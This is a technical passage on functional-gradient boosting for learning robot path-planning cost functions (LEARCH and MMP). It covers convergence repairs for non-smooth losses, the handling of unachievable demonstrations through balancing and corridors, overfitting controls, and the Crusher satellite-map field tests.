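Grubb and Bagnell propose two algorithms that converge for any convex objective. Both use the part of the gradient that a weak learner misses. In the pseudocode below, "fit h to r" means finding the weak learner nearest in direction to r and scaling it to match r as closely as possible.

Repeated projection boosts an approximation of the gradient itself before it takes a step:

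```
repeat for t = 1, ..., T:
    g ← subgradient of the objective at q
    r ← g
    s ← 0
    repeat t times:
        fit h to r
        s ← s + h
        r ← r − h
    q ← q − (step size) × s
```

Fitting the gradient is a smooth, strongly convex problem, so the geometric rate applies to the inner loop. After t fits, the squared length of the residual r is at most (1 − γ²)^t times that of g. In the example with two data points, the first step fits the entry for x₁ and the second fits the entry for x₂, so the algorithm follows the full gradient from round 2 on.

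Residual projection makes only one fit per round and saves the leftover for later:

```
r ← 0
repeat for t = 1, ..., T:
    r ← r + subgradient of the objective at q
    fit h to r
    q ← q − (step size) × h
    r ← r − h
```

An error that no weak learner has fitted builds up in r until it is larger than everything else in r. The length of r still stays below 2G/γ², where G is the greatest length of any gradient, because each round adds at most G to that length and each fit multiplies it by at most √(1 − γ²).

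The table compares ordinary boosting with residual projection on 2|q(x₁)| + |q(x₂)|, using a fixed step size of 0.15. When the two entries of r tie, the algorithm picks x₂.

| Round | Ordinary: q(x₁), q(x₂) | Ordinary: objective | Residual: q(x₁), q(x₂) | Residual: objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1 | 3 | 1, 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.7, 1 | 2.4 | 0.7, 1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.4, 1 | 1.8 | 0.7, 0.7 | 2.1 |
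| 3 | 0.1, 1 | 1.2 | 0.1, 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 4 | −0.2, 1 | 1.4 | 0.1, 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.1, 1 | 1.2 | −0.5, 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 6 | −0.2, 1 | 1.4 | −0.5, 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 0.1, 1 | 1.2 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3 |

Residual projection overshoots in round 5 because the residual left from earlier rounds enlarges the step. Its convergence proof relies on shrinking step sizes, which damp these overshoots.

The bounds concern the average of R − R* over all T rounds, because the objective can go up as well as down along the way. The best round is at least as good as the average, so it makes sense to keep the best cost function instead of the last. These are the rates, leaving out constants that depend on G, on κ and on the size of the functions:

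| | Repeated projection | Residual projection |
|---|---|---|
| Weak learners after T rounds | T(T + 1)/2 | T |
| Planner runs per map | T | T |
| Average gap, strongly convex objective | (ln T)/T + 1/(γ²T) | (ln T)/(γ⁴T) |
| Average gap, any convex objective | 1/√T + 1/(γ²T) | 1/(γ⁴√T) |

For repeated projection on a general convex objective, the last term of the bound in both the preprint and the proceedings version is 2FG(1 − γ²)/γ², where F limits the size of the functions. This term does not shrink with T, so the printed bound would allow a permanent error. This is a mistake, because in the proof the projection errors of all T rounds add up to a constant of roughly this size, and averaging over the rounds divides that constant by T.

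For a LEARCH user, the choice between repeated and residual projection depends on which resource is scarce. With 100 planner runs per map, repeated projection fits 5,050 weak learners and residual projection fits 100. The extra fits add only training time if the weak learners are linear, but if they are trees, the robot will be slow because it has to evaluate all 5,050 for every cell. The bounds for repeated projection also depend less on the edge γ, with a factor of 1/γ² instead of 1/γ⁴.

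The bounds are too loose for deciding how long to train. For residual projection on a general convex objective with an edge of 0.5 and G = 1, the main term of the bound is 64/√T, which falls below 0.1 only after about 410,000 rounds.

### Tests on planning, ranking and classification

Grubb and Bagnell compared ordinary boosting with both repairs on three kinds of task and called the results preliminary. In the imitation learning task, they trained on the MMP objective with a sample planning data set, using neural networks with 5 hidden units as weak learners. They measured the loss on test examples as the number of weak learners grew. The ranking task used web-search data from Microsoft, and the classification tasks used four standard data sets. The weak learners for ranking and classification were decision stumps, which are trees with a single split.

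Ordinary boosting failed most clearly on two of the classification data sets, connect4 and letter. It kept cycling through the same weak learners, much as in the two-point example, while both repairs approached the best possible training performance at similar rates. Grubb and Bagnell do not describe ordinary boosting as failing to converge on the other tasks. A network with five hidden units can change the costs of several terrains at once, so it should leave less of the gradient unfitted than a stump does. The planning task is a single data set, though, so it cannot show how often LEARCH stalls in practice.

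### Later methods for non-smooth losses

Hu, Bagnell and colleagues adapted residual projection to streaming data in 2017. For strongly convex objectives with kinks, they prove the same (ln T)/(γ⁴T) rate, where T is the number of weak learners. (They define the edge as the square of Grubb and Bagnell's, so their formulas look different.) Their algorithm also moves every partial prediction back into an allowed range. If each example is a whole map and the prediction is its cost map, this step amounts to truncating costs at a minimum. Their proof therefore seems to cover a residual version of boosted MMP with truncated costs, provided the objective includes a quadratic penalty on the costs.

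*Proximal boosting and its acceleration* (Fouillen, Boyer and Sangnier, 2018) instead changes the direction that the weak learner has to fit, replacing the subgradient with a proximal step. The method finds the point that minimises the objective plus a penalty on the squared distance from the current predictions, and fits the weak learner to the difference between that point and the current predictions. In round 3 of the table, ordinary boosting has reached q(x₁) = 0.1 and q(x₂) = 1. With a penalty of the squared distance divided by 0.3, the minimising point is (0, 0.85). The predictions must change by 0.1 at x₁ and 0.15 at x₂, so the algorithm updates q(x₂) and avoids the stall.

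Fouillen and colleagues prove a geometric rate for proximal boosting only when the objective is both smooth and strongly convex, and they acknowledge that this is restrictive for a method aimed at non-differentiable losses. Without those assumptions, they show that the objective converges to its minimum if the predictions stay bounded and the fitting errors have a finite sum, a condition that small trees may not meet. In their experiments, training still converged at a nearly geometric rate on non-differentiable losses, and ordinary boosting did far worse. Proximal boosting would take more computation for MMP because a path links the costs of many cells, so each proximal step would require many planner runs. Their losses treat each data point separately, which gives the step a simple formula.

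Bundle methods suit the MMP objective better than subgradient descent because the objective is a maximum of affine functions. Each planner run yields one of these functions, which subgradient descent uses once and discards. A bundle method keeps them all and minimises their maximum plus a regularisation term. Smola, Vishwanathan and Le prove in *Bundle Methods for Machine Learning* that, for general convex problems, this takes on the order of 1/ε steps to come within ε of the minimum. A rate of 1/√T corresponds to 1/ε² steps, so an accuracy of 0.01 requires on the order of 100 steps instead of 10,000. The 2009 paper by Ratliff and colleagues cites a workshop paper from the same year by Ratliff and Bagnell, *Functional Bundle Methods*, which, judging by its title, extends the approach to learning functions instead of weights.

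### Convergence of exponentiated steps

Grubb and Bagnell's bounds apply to additive steps. Their proofs track the squared distance between the current function and the best one. For exponentiated steps along the exact gradient, the KL divergence can take the place of the squared distance. Treat the cost function as a list of positive numbers, one for each feature vector on the training maps. Let c* be the best such list, cₜ the list in round t, and Dₜ the divergence

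Dₜ = Σ_f [ c* log(c*/cₜ) − c* + cₜ ].

An update that multiplies cₜ by e^(−αg) changes the divergence by

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = Σ_f [ αg c* + cₜ (e^(−αg) − 1) ].

As long as αg never falls below −1, e^(−αg) is at most 1 − αg + α²g². The change is therefore at most

α Σ_f g (c* − cₜ) + α² Σ_f cₜ g².

By convexity, Σ_f g (c* − cₜ) is at most R[c*] − R[cₜ]. Whenever the gap to the minimum is large, the costs therefore move closer to c*, and they cannot do so indefinitely because the divergence is never negative. Adding up T rounds gives

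average gap ≤ D₁/(αT) + αB,

where B is the largest value that Σ_f cₜ g² takes. With α proportional to 1/√T, the bound shrinks like 1/√T. On the grass map, with c* equal to 1 for road and 1.75 for grass, D₁ is 0.23 and B is 52. The bound guarantees an average gap below 0.5 after about 190 rounds. With the step size that the bound recommends, the objective actually reaches zero after 13.

This is the usual analysis of mirror descent, which generalizes gradient descent by allowing measures of distance other than the squared one. It does not apply directly to LEARCH, because LEARCH replaces −g with a weak learner h, and convexity does not bound Σ_f h (c* − cₜ). One would have to combine the analysis with something like residual projection. Hu and colleagues mention mirror descent as a possible extension of their streaming method but do not work it out.

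*AdaBoost and Forward Stagewise Regression are First-Order Convex Optimization Methods* (2013) proves that AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm for classification, performs mirror descent. But AdaBoost's multiplicative updates change the weights of the training examples, whereas LEARCH's change the learned costs.

### From training maps to new ones

Grubb and Bagnell analyse only the training objective. *Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2007) covers both convergence and generalisation for linear costs. Ratliff and colleagues later note that the resulting guarantee does not get worse as the map gets larger. This matters because a finer grid can multiply the number of cells without adding demonstrations. In his thesis, Ratliff describes the linear setting as having strong generalisation bounds and the nonlinear versions as practical. Hu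 and colleagues' bound also covers the expected loss of boosted functions on new examples, but only in the limit of unlimited training data, and a robotics team may have a few hundred demonstrations.

LEARCH relies on early stopping anyway, so better convergence in training may bring no benefit on new data. Fouillen and colleagues compared the methods on 20 synthetic data sets for each loss and recorded the lowest validation error over a range of settings, with trees of depth 5 or less:

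| Loss | Ordinary boosting | Residual projection | Proximal boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Hinge loss | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.32 |

The standard deviations are between 0.02 and 0.07. With the hinge loss, residual projection had reached a much lower training loss than ordinary boosting in an earlier test on the same kind of data, but its validation error was the highest of the three.

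## Demonstrations that no cost function can reproduce

Suppose an expert drives left around a pond in a uniform field of grass, crossing 12 cells, when going right would have crossed only 10. For any positive cost per grass cell, the route on the right has a lower total cost, so the planner never returns the expert's path. The demonstration is unachievable, meaning that no cost function over the available features makes the planner choose it.

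A noisy demonstration is wrong only on a small scale. For instance, the expert may cut through the edge of a wood when a path one cell to the side would have been a better example. Demonstrations are inconsistent if each can be reproduced by some cost function but no single cost function can reproduce them all, as when one driver crosses gravel that another drives around in the same situation.

Whether a cost function can reproduce a demonstration depends on the features and the planner as well as the expert. Some drivers keep well away from every obstacle. A cost function can learn this habit if the cells have a feature for the distance to the nearest obstacle. Without that feature, grass beside an obstacle has the same features as grass farther out, and Ratliff and colleagues point out that no cost function can then explain a gap wider than the planner's own allowance for the robot's size.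 Similarly, a cost function that covers only terrain can't learn a driver's dislike of sharp turns. Silver (2010), in *Learning Preference Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots in Complex Domains*, also learned driving styles and preferences among manoeuvres from demonstrations.

Throwing out the unachievable examples would waste too much data. Ratliff and colleagues say that a high percentage of human examples are slightly unachievable, often because they are a few per cent longer than necessary. Silver and colleagues add that asking an expert to clean the data takes time that learning was supposed to save, and that an expert who could not avoid a small error may also miss it afterwards.

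### How a detour keeps lowering costs

On the pond map every cell has the same feature vector, so every cell has the same cost c, the cost of grass. The demonstrated path has 12 cells and the planner's path has 10. Without the loss field, the objective is 12c − 10c = 2c, and the functional gradient has a single entry, 12 − 10 = 2, whatever the value of c. The objective keeps falling as c approaches zero, but exponentiated updates never reach zero, so learning never finishes.

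Subtracting the counts makes the weak learner output −1 in every round, so twenty rounds with steps of 0.25 reduce the cost of grass to 0.007. Keeping both labels makes it output (10 − 12)/(10 + 12), about −0.09, so the same twenty rounds reduce the cost only to 0.63.

A lower cost for grass does no harm on a map that has nothing else. It matters on other maps, where grass competes with road. Take the map from earlier sections, on which the expert drives over 6 cells of road to avoid a shortcut across 4 cells of grass, and add three detours like the one around the pond:

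| Terrain | Planned visits | Demonstrated visits | Net count | Share of planned visits | Share of demonstrated visits | Difference in shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 34 | 36 | −2 | 1 | 0.857 | +0.143 |
| Road | 0 | 6 | −6 | 0 | 0.143 | −0.143 |

Both net counts are negative, so a classifier that can output only −1 and +1 fits best by outputting −1 everywhere, as does a regression tree trained on the subtracted counts. The costs of grass and road then fall at the same rate, so their ratio stays at 1 and the planner keeps taking the shortcut. A tree trained with both labels kept would do better, because it outputs −0.03 for grass and −1 for road.

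Silver and colleagues describe the result as an artificially reduced dynamic range. This is correct when the detours cross one of the higher-cost terrains, as they do here. Detours over the lowest-cost terrain would widen the range and make the planner too willing to go a long way around by road.

### Dividing each path's counts by their total

The remedy is to compare shares of visits instead of numbers of visits. With P for the total of the planned counts p(f) and D for the total of the demonstrated counts d(f), the balanced downhill direction is

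p(f)/P − d(f)/D.

On the pond map this is 10/10 − 12/12 = 0, so the cost of grass doesn't change. The last column of the table is positive for grass and negative for road, which is the correction needed on the road map. The differences always add up to zero because each set of shares adds up to 1, so a balanced step cannot push every terrain in the same direction.

Some of the bias remains when detours and useful examples share a data set. Once the planner takes the road, the planned paths cross 30 cells of grass and 6 of road, while the demonstrated paths cross 36 and 6. The balanced difference for grass is then 30/36 − 36/42, or about −0.024, which pulls the planner back towards the shortcut one sixth as strongly as the correction in the table. Dividing the counts separately on each map would remove this bias, since each detour would contribute exactly zero, but a demonstration of 10 cells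 would then have as much influence as one of 1,000. Silver and colleagues pool the counts of all the examples before dividing.

A balanced step should still lower the objective. Ratliff and colleagues prove this for a version that divides each list of counts by its length, ‖p‖ or ‖d‖, the square root of the sum of its squares. This is L2 normalisation, and dividing by the totals is L1 normalisation. The inner product of the original and the L2-normalised directions is

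Σ_f [p(f) − d(f)] [p(f)/‖p‖ − d(f)/‖d‖] = ‖p‖ + ‖d‖ − ⟨p, d⟩ (1/‖p‖ + 1/‖d‖),

where ⟨p, d⟩ is the sum of p(f)d(f). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ⟨p, d⟩ is at most ‖p‖‖d‖, and it equals that limit only if one list is a multiple of the other. Putting the limit into the formula gives ‖p‖ + ‖d‖ − ‖d‖ − ‖p‖ = 0. The inner product is therefore positive, and a small step along the exact balanced direction lowers the objective, unless the two lists are proportional. In that case the balanced direction is zero and learning stops.

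Silver and colleagues give a similar proof for L1 normalisation, but it has a gap. Putting the same limit into the L1 formula leaves

(‖p‖ − ‖d‖)(‖p‖/P − ‖d‖/D),

which is zero for proportional lists and can be negative for others. Suppose the planned path crosses 18 cells of grass and 2 of road, and the demonstrated path crosses 24 and 6. The original direction is (−6, −4) and the L1-balanced one is (0.1, −0.1), so their inner product is −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2. A small balanced step would raise the objective.

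This failure is fairly harmless. The demonstrated path in the example crosses more of both terrains than the planned path, so no cost function can reproduce it, and the original gradient only lowers the cost of both terrains. The balanced step responds to the one useful fact in the example, that the expert spent a larger share of the path on road.

L1 normalisation also suits real measurements better. If no two cells of grass have exactly the same features, the L2 version gives each planned cell a weight of 1/√10 and each demonstrated cell a weight of 1/√12. The totals are 3.16 and 3.46, so a weak learner that cannot distinguish the cells still lowers the cost of grass, at about half the original rate. With L1 normalisation, both totals are 1 and the bias disappears. Ratliff and colleagues report that the two versions gave similar results in practice.

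The detailed listing by Silver and colleagues differs from their formula. The listing subtracts the counts of identical feature vectors before dividing by the number of feature vectors left with each label. On uniform grass, this leaves a single data point labelled −1, and the balancing has no effect. With measured features, it leaves roughly ten points of one label and twelve of the other, as it should.

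Silver and colleagues tested balancing on simulated and human-drawn paths. For the simulated paths, they made up a cost function for the overhead features of one area, used it to plan paths between random points, and trained LEARCH on the results. A cost function could therefore reproduce every path, and balanced and ordinary training did about equally well. When they trained on paths that people had drawn, balanced training did significantly better on held-out paths, measured by the cost of the held-out path divided by the cost of the planner's path, which is 1 for perfect agreement. If balancing were simply a better way to train, it should have helped on the simulated paths too, so the comparison supports both the method and the explanation that it helps with demonstrations no cost function can reproduce.

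Ratliff and colleagues also found that normalised gradients gave a lower validation loss on overhead maps, in tests with up to about 40 training paths. Silver and colleagues found the same on data from Crusher's own sensors. The effect on individual costs can be small. In an illustration with three drawn paths, one of them unachievable, balancing raised the cost of grass by about 12 per cent, which was enough for the planner to reproduce a path it had missed before.

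### A corridor around the demonstrated path

Balancing does not help when a drawn path crosses a few cells of trees. Suppose that on one map the drawn path crosses 8 cells of grass and 2 of trees, while a path one cell to the side crosses 10 cells of grass. On a second map, the expert crosses 6 cells of grass to avoid one cell of trees, so trees must cost more than six times as much as grass. When trees cost more than grass but less than six times as much, the planner avoids them on the first map and crosses them on the second. It then crosses one cell of trees in total and the expert crosses two, so the net count is 1 − 2 = −1 and the cost of trees falls when it should rise. The balanced difference, 1/11 − 2/16, is also negative.

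Corridor replanning treats the demonstrated path as a rough guide to where the best path runs. In each round, the planner finds the lowest-cost path that stays within a distance β of the demonstrated one, and this path replaces the demonstration in the data set. On the first map, the replacement is the path of 10 grass cells. The planner also returns this path when it is not restricted to the corridor, so the counts cancel. The second map then raises the cost of trees with no opposing change from the first. The planner can find the new target if every cell outside the corridor is blocked, but this requires a second planner run per map in each round.

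With Cᵢ for the set of paths inside the corridor on map i, the objective becomes

(1/N) Σᵢ [ min over μ in Cᵢ of Σₓ c(fᵢ(x)) μ(x) − min over μ in Gᵢ of Σₓ (c(fᵢ(x)) − lᵢ(x)) μ(x) ].

The left-hand term used to be the cost of one fixed path, which is linear in c. It is now a minimum over many paths, which is concave, and the objective is no longer convex. For example, suppose the corridor contains a lane of 4 road cells and a lane of 4 ditch cells, and a route outside it has a loss-augmented cost of 2. Ignoring losses inside the corridor, the objective is 4 − 2 = 2 if each road cell costs 1 and each ditch cell costs 3, and it is also 2 if those costs are swapped. Halfway between, where both kinds of cell cost 2, the objective is 8 − 2 = 6, but a convex function could be at most 2 there.

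Training can therefore go wrong, depending on the initial costs. If the ditch has a slightly lower cost than the road at first, the ditch lane becomes the target, and each round lowers the cost of ditches further, even though the expert drove on the road. Ratliff and colleagues acknowledge that a single path can lead to a poor cost function, but they found that with more than a few examples, all the local minima they reached were quite satisfactory. They did not prove this, but it is plausible because other demonstrations avoid ditches that lie outside their corridors.

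In the overhead tests, small corridors lowered the validation loss, but the improvement disappeared as the corridors grew and smoothed away real information. Silver and colleagues measured the loss against the validation paths as drawn, without replanning them, so the corridors could not lower the loss by changing the paths used to measure it. The pattern was similar on Crusher's sensor data, but the losses plotted for different corridor widths all lie between 0.588 and 0.604, a range of less than 3 per cent. The effect on a particular terrain can be much larger. In one example with two paths drawn slightly too close to trees, replanning within corridors tripled the average cost of the trees, which let the planner match a path that it had missed.

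A corridor does not solve the pond problem, because the shorter way around the pond lies outside the corridor. Ratliff and colleagues suggest using separate corridors when an expert considers two routes equally good, and narrowing a corridor where precision matters. Otherwise, one can choose the width using validation loss.

### Maps that change as the robot drives

With satellite images, the expert and the planner look at the same fixed map. Crusher's main onboard perception system sees only about 20 metres ahead, and the features of a rock change as the robot approaches it. Silver and colleagues adapted LEARCH to these conditions in their 2009 paper on dynamic imitation learning. One recorded drive provides many training examples:

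1. For each moment of the drive, software reconstructs the features that the robot had at that moment from the recorded sensor data.
2. The rest of the drive, from that moment to the goal, serves as the demonstrated path.
3. The planner plans to the goal, using the learned costs for ground that the sensors have seen and some other source, such as a satellite map or a constant, for the rest.
4. The data set takes in visits to the seen cells only, and a single cost function learns from all the moments together.

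Costs beyond the sensors' range never enter the gradient, but they affect the planned path, so the learned cost function suits one particular source of distant costs. A driver who knows what lies behind the next hill may also turn for a reason missing from the robot's map. Corridor replanning helps with this too, because the corridor restricts only the part of the path within the sensors' range. Even with a corridor of zero width, the planner can choose the distant part of the target path to fit the robot's own map.

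The path an expert later drives can also differ from the expert's plan at the time. Suppose a driver heads for a gap between bushes, sees that it is a dead end, and turns back. On the map from before the discovery, the recorded path makes a long detour over open ground for no visible reason, like the detour around the pond. Recording the driver's plan at every moment would solve this, but Silver and colleagues considered it too tedious and expensive.

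They filter out such moments instead. The program first fits a cost function to one drive alone, using weak learners more flexible than those intended for the final model. Each moment contributes one term to the objective, and the program removes the moments whose terms are statistical outliers. If even an overly complex cost function cannot explain a moment, that moment is probably a bad example, and a simpler function could not explain it either. Some removed moments may be correct driving that the features cannot account for. The final training could not have learned from them anyway, and an engineer can inspect them to find out which feature is missing.

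In a test on a single drive, the filter removed about 10 per cent of the moments. The loss on the remaining ones fell from 0.532 to 0.493, and the validation loss fell from 0.596 to 0.582. Some improvement on the remaining moments is expected, because the cost function no longer has to fit the removed ones. The validation result is more informative, but a gain of about 2 per cent from one drive is weak evidence.

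Crusher's local planner also makes some demonstrations unachievable. It chooses from a fairly small set of short manoeuvres and then replans, so even with ideal costs a single plan can rarely match the driver's path exactly. Silver and colleagues therefore replace the driver's path with the manoeuvre that best approximates it. To find that manoeuvre, they first learn costs for the global planner, which has no limits on turning and can follow the driver more closely. They then score each manoeuvre by its average learned cost plus a penalty for path length, whose weight they tune on validation data, and the lowest-scoring manoeuvre becomes the new target. They use the average because costs learned for the global planner are generally too low for the local one, so the total cost would be a poor guide to which manoeuvre the driver would have preferred.

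## Overfitting with many perceptual features, and the Crusher robot tests

A learner with many features can overfit even flawless demonstrations. Suppose the demonstrated paths on one site contain six real choices between two routes, and the cells have 50 irrelevant features, each equally likely to be higher on either route. The chance that a particular feature is higher on the rejected route all six times, or lower all six times, is 2/64. The chance that at least one of the 50 features does this is about 80 per cent. A weak learner that splits on such a feature fits every choice the expert made but will not generalize to the next site. With twelve choices, the chance of at least one such feature falls to about 2 per cent.

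### Many cells but few choices

LEARCH labels cells, so its data sets look large. Crusher's onboard costs came from about 3 kilometres of expert driving, and Silver and colleagues argue that this was enough because it supplied hundreds of thousands of examples of places to drive and millions of places to avoid. But neighbouring cells are nearly identical, and the sensors record the same ground many times as the robot approaches it. These sensors see about 20 metres, so 3 kilometres contain only about 150 non-overlapping stretches of ground. The driver probably made closer to 150 separate decisions than 100,000.

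Correlated features make accidental matches less likely, because five near-copies of one measurement offer only one chance of a coincidence. But they make it harder to tell which property the expert cared about, as with density and roughness on the grass map.

A flexible weak learner can also memorise places. Overhead features often include copies of the image blurred over a wide area. These change slowly across the map, so a narrow range of values, say 0.41 to 0.43, might occur in only one clearing. If the planner went wrong there, a regression tree can isolate that range with two splits and reduce the training loss by raising the cost of that clearing.

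The loop makes overfitting worse in later rounds. With 40 maps and paths of 200 cells, the planned and demonstrated paths at first differ almost everywhere, which gives up to 16,000 labelled cells. Once the planner matches the expert on 38 maps, subtracting the visitation counts removes those maps from the data. The next weak learner trains on at most 800 cells from the other two maps, and nothing in its data penalizes cost changes that spoil the paths on the 38 matched maps. Keeping both labels for cells that lie on both paths, as the 2009 algorithm does, reduces this risk.

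### Limiting what the cost function can learn

The most direct way to control overfitting is to limit the size of the weak learner. A tree with a single split uses one feature, so if the log-cost is a sum of such trees, the cost is a product with one factor per feature. Such a cost cannot express a rule like "tall grass matters only on steep slopes". Trees with more leaves can express that rule, but they can also isolate the clearing. For neural networks, the number of hidden units controls the same trade-off.

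Linear weak learners are a special case, because their sum never becomes more complicated than one of them. The table gives the number of fitted values in the cost function after 100 rounds with 50 features, for some illustrative sizes:

| Weak learner | Fitted values after 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| Linear function | 51 |
| Regression tree with 8 leaves | 1,500 |
| Neural network with 5 hidden units | 26,100 |
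| Linear function, with five 8-leaf trees added as features | 131 |

The counts overstate the difference, since boosting adds each tree or network with a small weight. A linear function can also overfit, because with 51 weights it can usually fit six choices exactly, whatever the reasons for them. It has the advantage only when there are more choices than weights.

The second control is the number of rounds. Ratliff and colleagues justify stopping early, in place of the λ term, with an argument from boosting theory. After T rounds with step size α, the absolute weights of all the weak learners add up to at most αT, so the number of rounds limits this sum. For some boosted classifiers, adding learners in small steps gives nearly the same result as minimising the training loss under such a limit. Nobody has proved this for LEARCH's exponentiated updates, but the limit applies there too. In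 planning, stopping early should also help because the first rounds correct mistakes that occur on many maps, such as treating road and grass alike, while the last rounds correct mistakes on the two or three maps that remain.

For the same budget, a smaller step size limits the effect of a wrong split in any one round. Twenty rounds with steps of 0.25 and a hundred rounds with steps of 0.05 both have a budget of 5, but a wrong split can raise a cost by 28 per cent in one round in the first case and by 5 per cent in the second. The planner runs again after each round, so if the mistake matters on some training map, it can show up in the next data set before it has grown. The smaller steps take five times as many planner runs and, with trees or networks, make the final cost function five times as slow to evaluate.

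To decide how strict these controls should be, an engineer trains several cost functions with different weak learners and keeps the one with the lowest loss on held-out paths. Silver and colleagues note that this takes little extra human work. The held-out paths have to match how the cost function will be used. For satellite maps, someone draws new example paths at every site, so held-out paths from the same site are a fair test. Onboard costs have to work at sites nobody has driven, so held-out paths from the training site would not reveal the memorising described above.

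Choosing the setting with the lowest validation loss also makes that loss an underestimate of the setting's true loss. If ten equally good settings had independent measurement errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, the one with the lowest measured loss would appear about 0.015 better than it really is, on average. The Crusher team used validation data to choose corridor widths and other settings, and the differences between corridor widths on the sensor data were at most about 0.015.

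Averaging is another way to control overfitting with neural networks. A trained network's output depends on its random starting weights, so Ratliff and colleagues train a small network several times on the same data and average the outputs. If half of the variance in a network's errors comes from the starting weights and half from the data, averaging ten networks removes 45 per cent of the variance. The half from the data remains, because all ten networks are trained on the same six choices and the same misleading feature.

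### Four weak learners on satellite data

The Carnegie Mellon group tried four kinds of weak learner on overhead data for Crusher: linear functions, neural networks, regression trees, and linear functions with occasional tree-built features. The last kind is the hybrid mentioned earlier, in which a small regression tree becomes a new feature whenever the linear rounds stop making progress. With t₁, t₂ and so on for the trees, the cost function is

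c(f) = exp(wᵀf + v₁t₁(f) + v₂t₂(f) + …).

If a tree turns out to have captured an accident of one map, later rounds can shrink its weight.

According to Ratliff and colleagues, the nonlinear learners often did better on the training set and worse on the validation set. The linear cost with a few simple trees did well on both, and they judged it the best overall. Neither they nor Silver and colleagues in 2010 published losses for the four learners, so the size of the difference is unknown. They also don't report how large the trees and networks were. Smaller trees or fewer rounds might have eliminated the difference.

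The finding is compatible with the 2006 experiment, in which MMPBoost's ten-leaf trees easily beat a linear cost, because the features were different. The 2006 learner had only a grey image, blurred copies of it and a constant, and MMP found no linear combination of these that could pick out a road. Crusher's overhead data included colour classes, texture and elevation. When the features already distinguish most kinds of terrain, a more flexible cost function has less to add and is more likely to overfit.

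The nearest published numbers come from Crusher's own sensors. Silver and colleagues plotted the validation loss for cost functions with up to nine tree features. The first few trees lowered the loss, and later ones raised it again. All the losses lie between about 0.57 and 0.61, so the trees improved the match with the driver by at most 7 per cent over a linear cost.

Using few trees also makes evaluation faster. A sum of 100 trees with eight leaves each needs 300 comparisons per cell, while five such trees need 15, plus one weighted sum. Ratliff and colleagues remark that the result looks much like what engineers write by hand, a mostly linear formula with a few special cases.

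### Footsteps and grasps from small data sets

Two other experiments used small neural networks on problems that don't involve paths. In each, the "planner" scores every option in a list and returns the one with the lowest cost, so a demonstration supplies only two labelled points per round, the expert's option and the one the loss-augmented planner returned.

In the first experiment, a four-legged robot chose footholds from 961 locations. The networks had 15 hidden units, and their inputs described how far the robot would have to stretch, how stable its stance would be afterwards, and the shape of the ground under the foot. On a validation set, the team compared predicted and desired footholds in pictures. They also let the program choose a whole sequence of steps, each starting from the result of the one before. It picked the stable cracks between rocks that the expert had preferred, and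 on flat ground it kept to steps the legs could reach. But the team had collected the demonstrations on the same rocky terrain used in the sequence test, so that part of the test cannot rule out memorising.

The second experiment taught a three-fingered robot hand to grasp objects in simulation. Given the direction of approach, the program chose from 2,496 combinations of hand rotation, finger spread and distance from the object. Rays from the fingertips and palm measured the local shape of the object, and principal component analysis compressed these measurements to 15 numbers. The loss compared fingertip positions, regardless of which finger was in each position, because quite different settings can produce the same grasp.

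Ratliff and colleagues had only 23 demonstrations. They tested the network by holding out one example at a time and training on the other 22, which give 44 labelled points per round. Even a small network with 15 inputs and three hidden units has 52 weights, more than the number of points. They show ten of the held-out grasps beside the human's choice and conclude that the method typically generalises well, but they report no success rate, average loss or comparison with another method. One of the predictions was an odd grasp, which they attributed to the simple features.

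### Learned and engineered satellite maps

The method was tested on a much larger scale on Crusher, a robotic vehicle funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. *Learning for Autonomous Navigation* (Bagnell, Bradley and colleagues, 2010) explains that the programme called for safe travel in the least possible time between waypoints 0.2 to 2 kilometres apart. For terrain beyond the range of its sensors, the robot uses a map made beforehand from satellite and aerial data.

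Until 2006, engineers built these maps with the system that Silver, Sofman and colleagues (2006), in *Experimental Analysis of Overhead Data Processing To Support Long Range Navigation*, had tested over more than 50 kilometres of driving. A classifier sorted the ground into types, and for the map in the comparison below an engineer then chose a cost for each type. The comparison covered about 60 square kilometres at a resolution of 60 centimetres. A member of the Crusher team who had not worked on the overhead costs drew the validation paths. On those paths, the learned map averaged a loss of 0.551, which is 18 per cent below the engineered map's 0.675. (The 2010 paper puts the reduction at 23 per cent, which is roughly how far the engineered loss exceeds the learned one.)

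A loss of 0 means the planned path exactly follows the drawn one, and a loss near 1 means it is far away throughout. Even the learned map therefore left a good deal of disagreement, though the amount is hard to judge because the loss depends on a distance scale that the papers do not give.

A smaller test, on a site of 2 square kilometres, separates two reasons for the improvement. Silver and colleagues trained LEARCH once on all the features and once on nothing but the output of the terrain classifier, which has five dimensions:

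| Map | Expert's time | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, costs tuned by hand | 40 + 20 minutes | 0.56 |
| Classifier, costs learned from drawn paths | 40 + 12 minutes | 0.52 |
| All features, costs learned from drawn paths | 12 minutes | 0.43 |

With the same five inputs, learning beat hand tuning by 0.04. Using all the features gained another 0.09. Reducing the features to a few classes can prevent overfitting, but here the lost information hurt more than the reduction helped. The test covers only one small site and one set of drawn paths, and the times exclude processing raw images into features, which both approaches need.

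### Two courses, driven once with each map

In each of two field experiments, held several months apart at different sites, Crusher drove the same course with each map. At the second site, it also drove the course without a map. The team scored each run by adding up the costs that the robot's onboard perception system assigned to the ground Crusher crossed.

| Run | Distance (km) | Average speed (m/s) | Total cost | Cost per km | Highest cost |
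|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course 1, learned map | 6.63 | 2.59 | 11,108 | 1,675 | 23.6 |
| Course 1, engineered map | 6.49 | 2.38 | 14,385 | 2,216 | 264.5 |
| Course 2, learned map | 6.01 | 2.32 | 17,942 | 2,985 | 100.2 |
| Course 2, engineered map | 5.81 | 2.23 | 21,220 | 3,652 | 517.9 |
| Course 2, no map | 6.19 | 1.65 | 26,693 | 4,312 | 224.9 |

With the learned map, Crusher drove 2 to 3 per cent farther but incurred 23 per cent less cost on the first course and 15 per cent less on the second. The programme's goal was the shortest time, and the learned map saved little. Distance divided by average speed gives about 43 minutes with the learned map and 45 with the other on the first course, and about 43 minutes with either map on the second. The run without a map took more than an hour.

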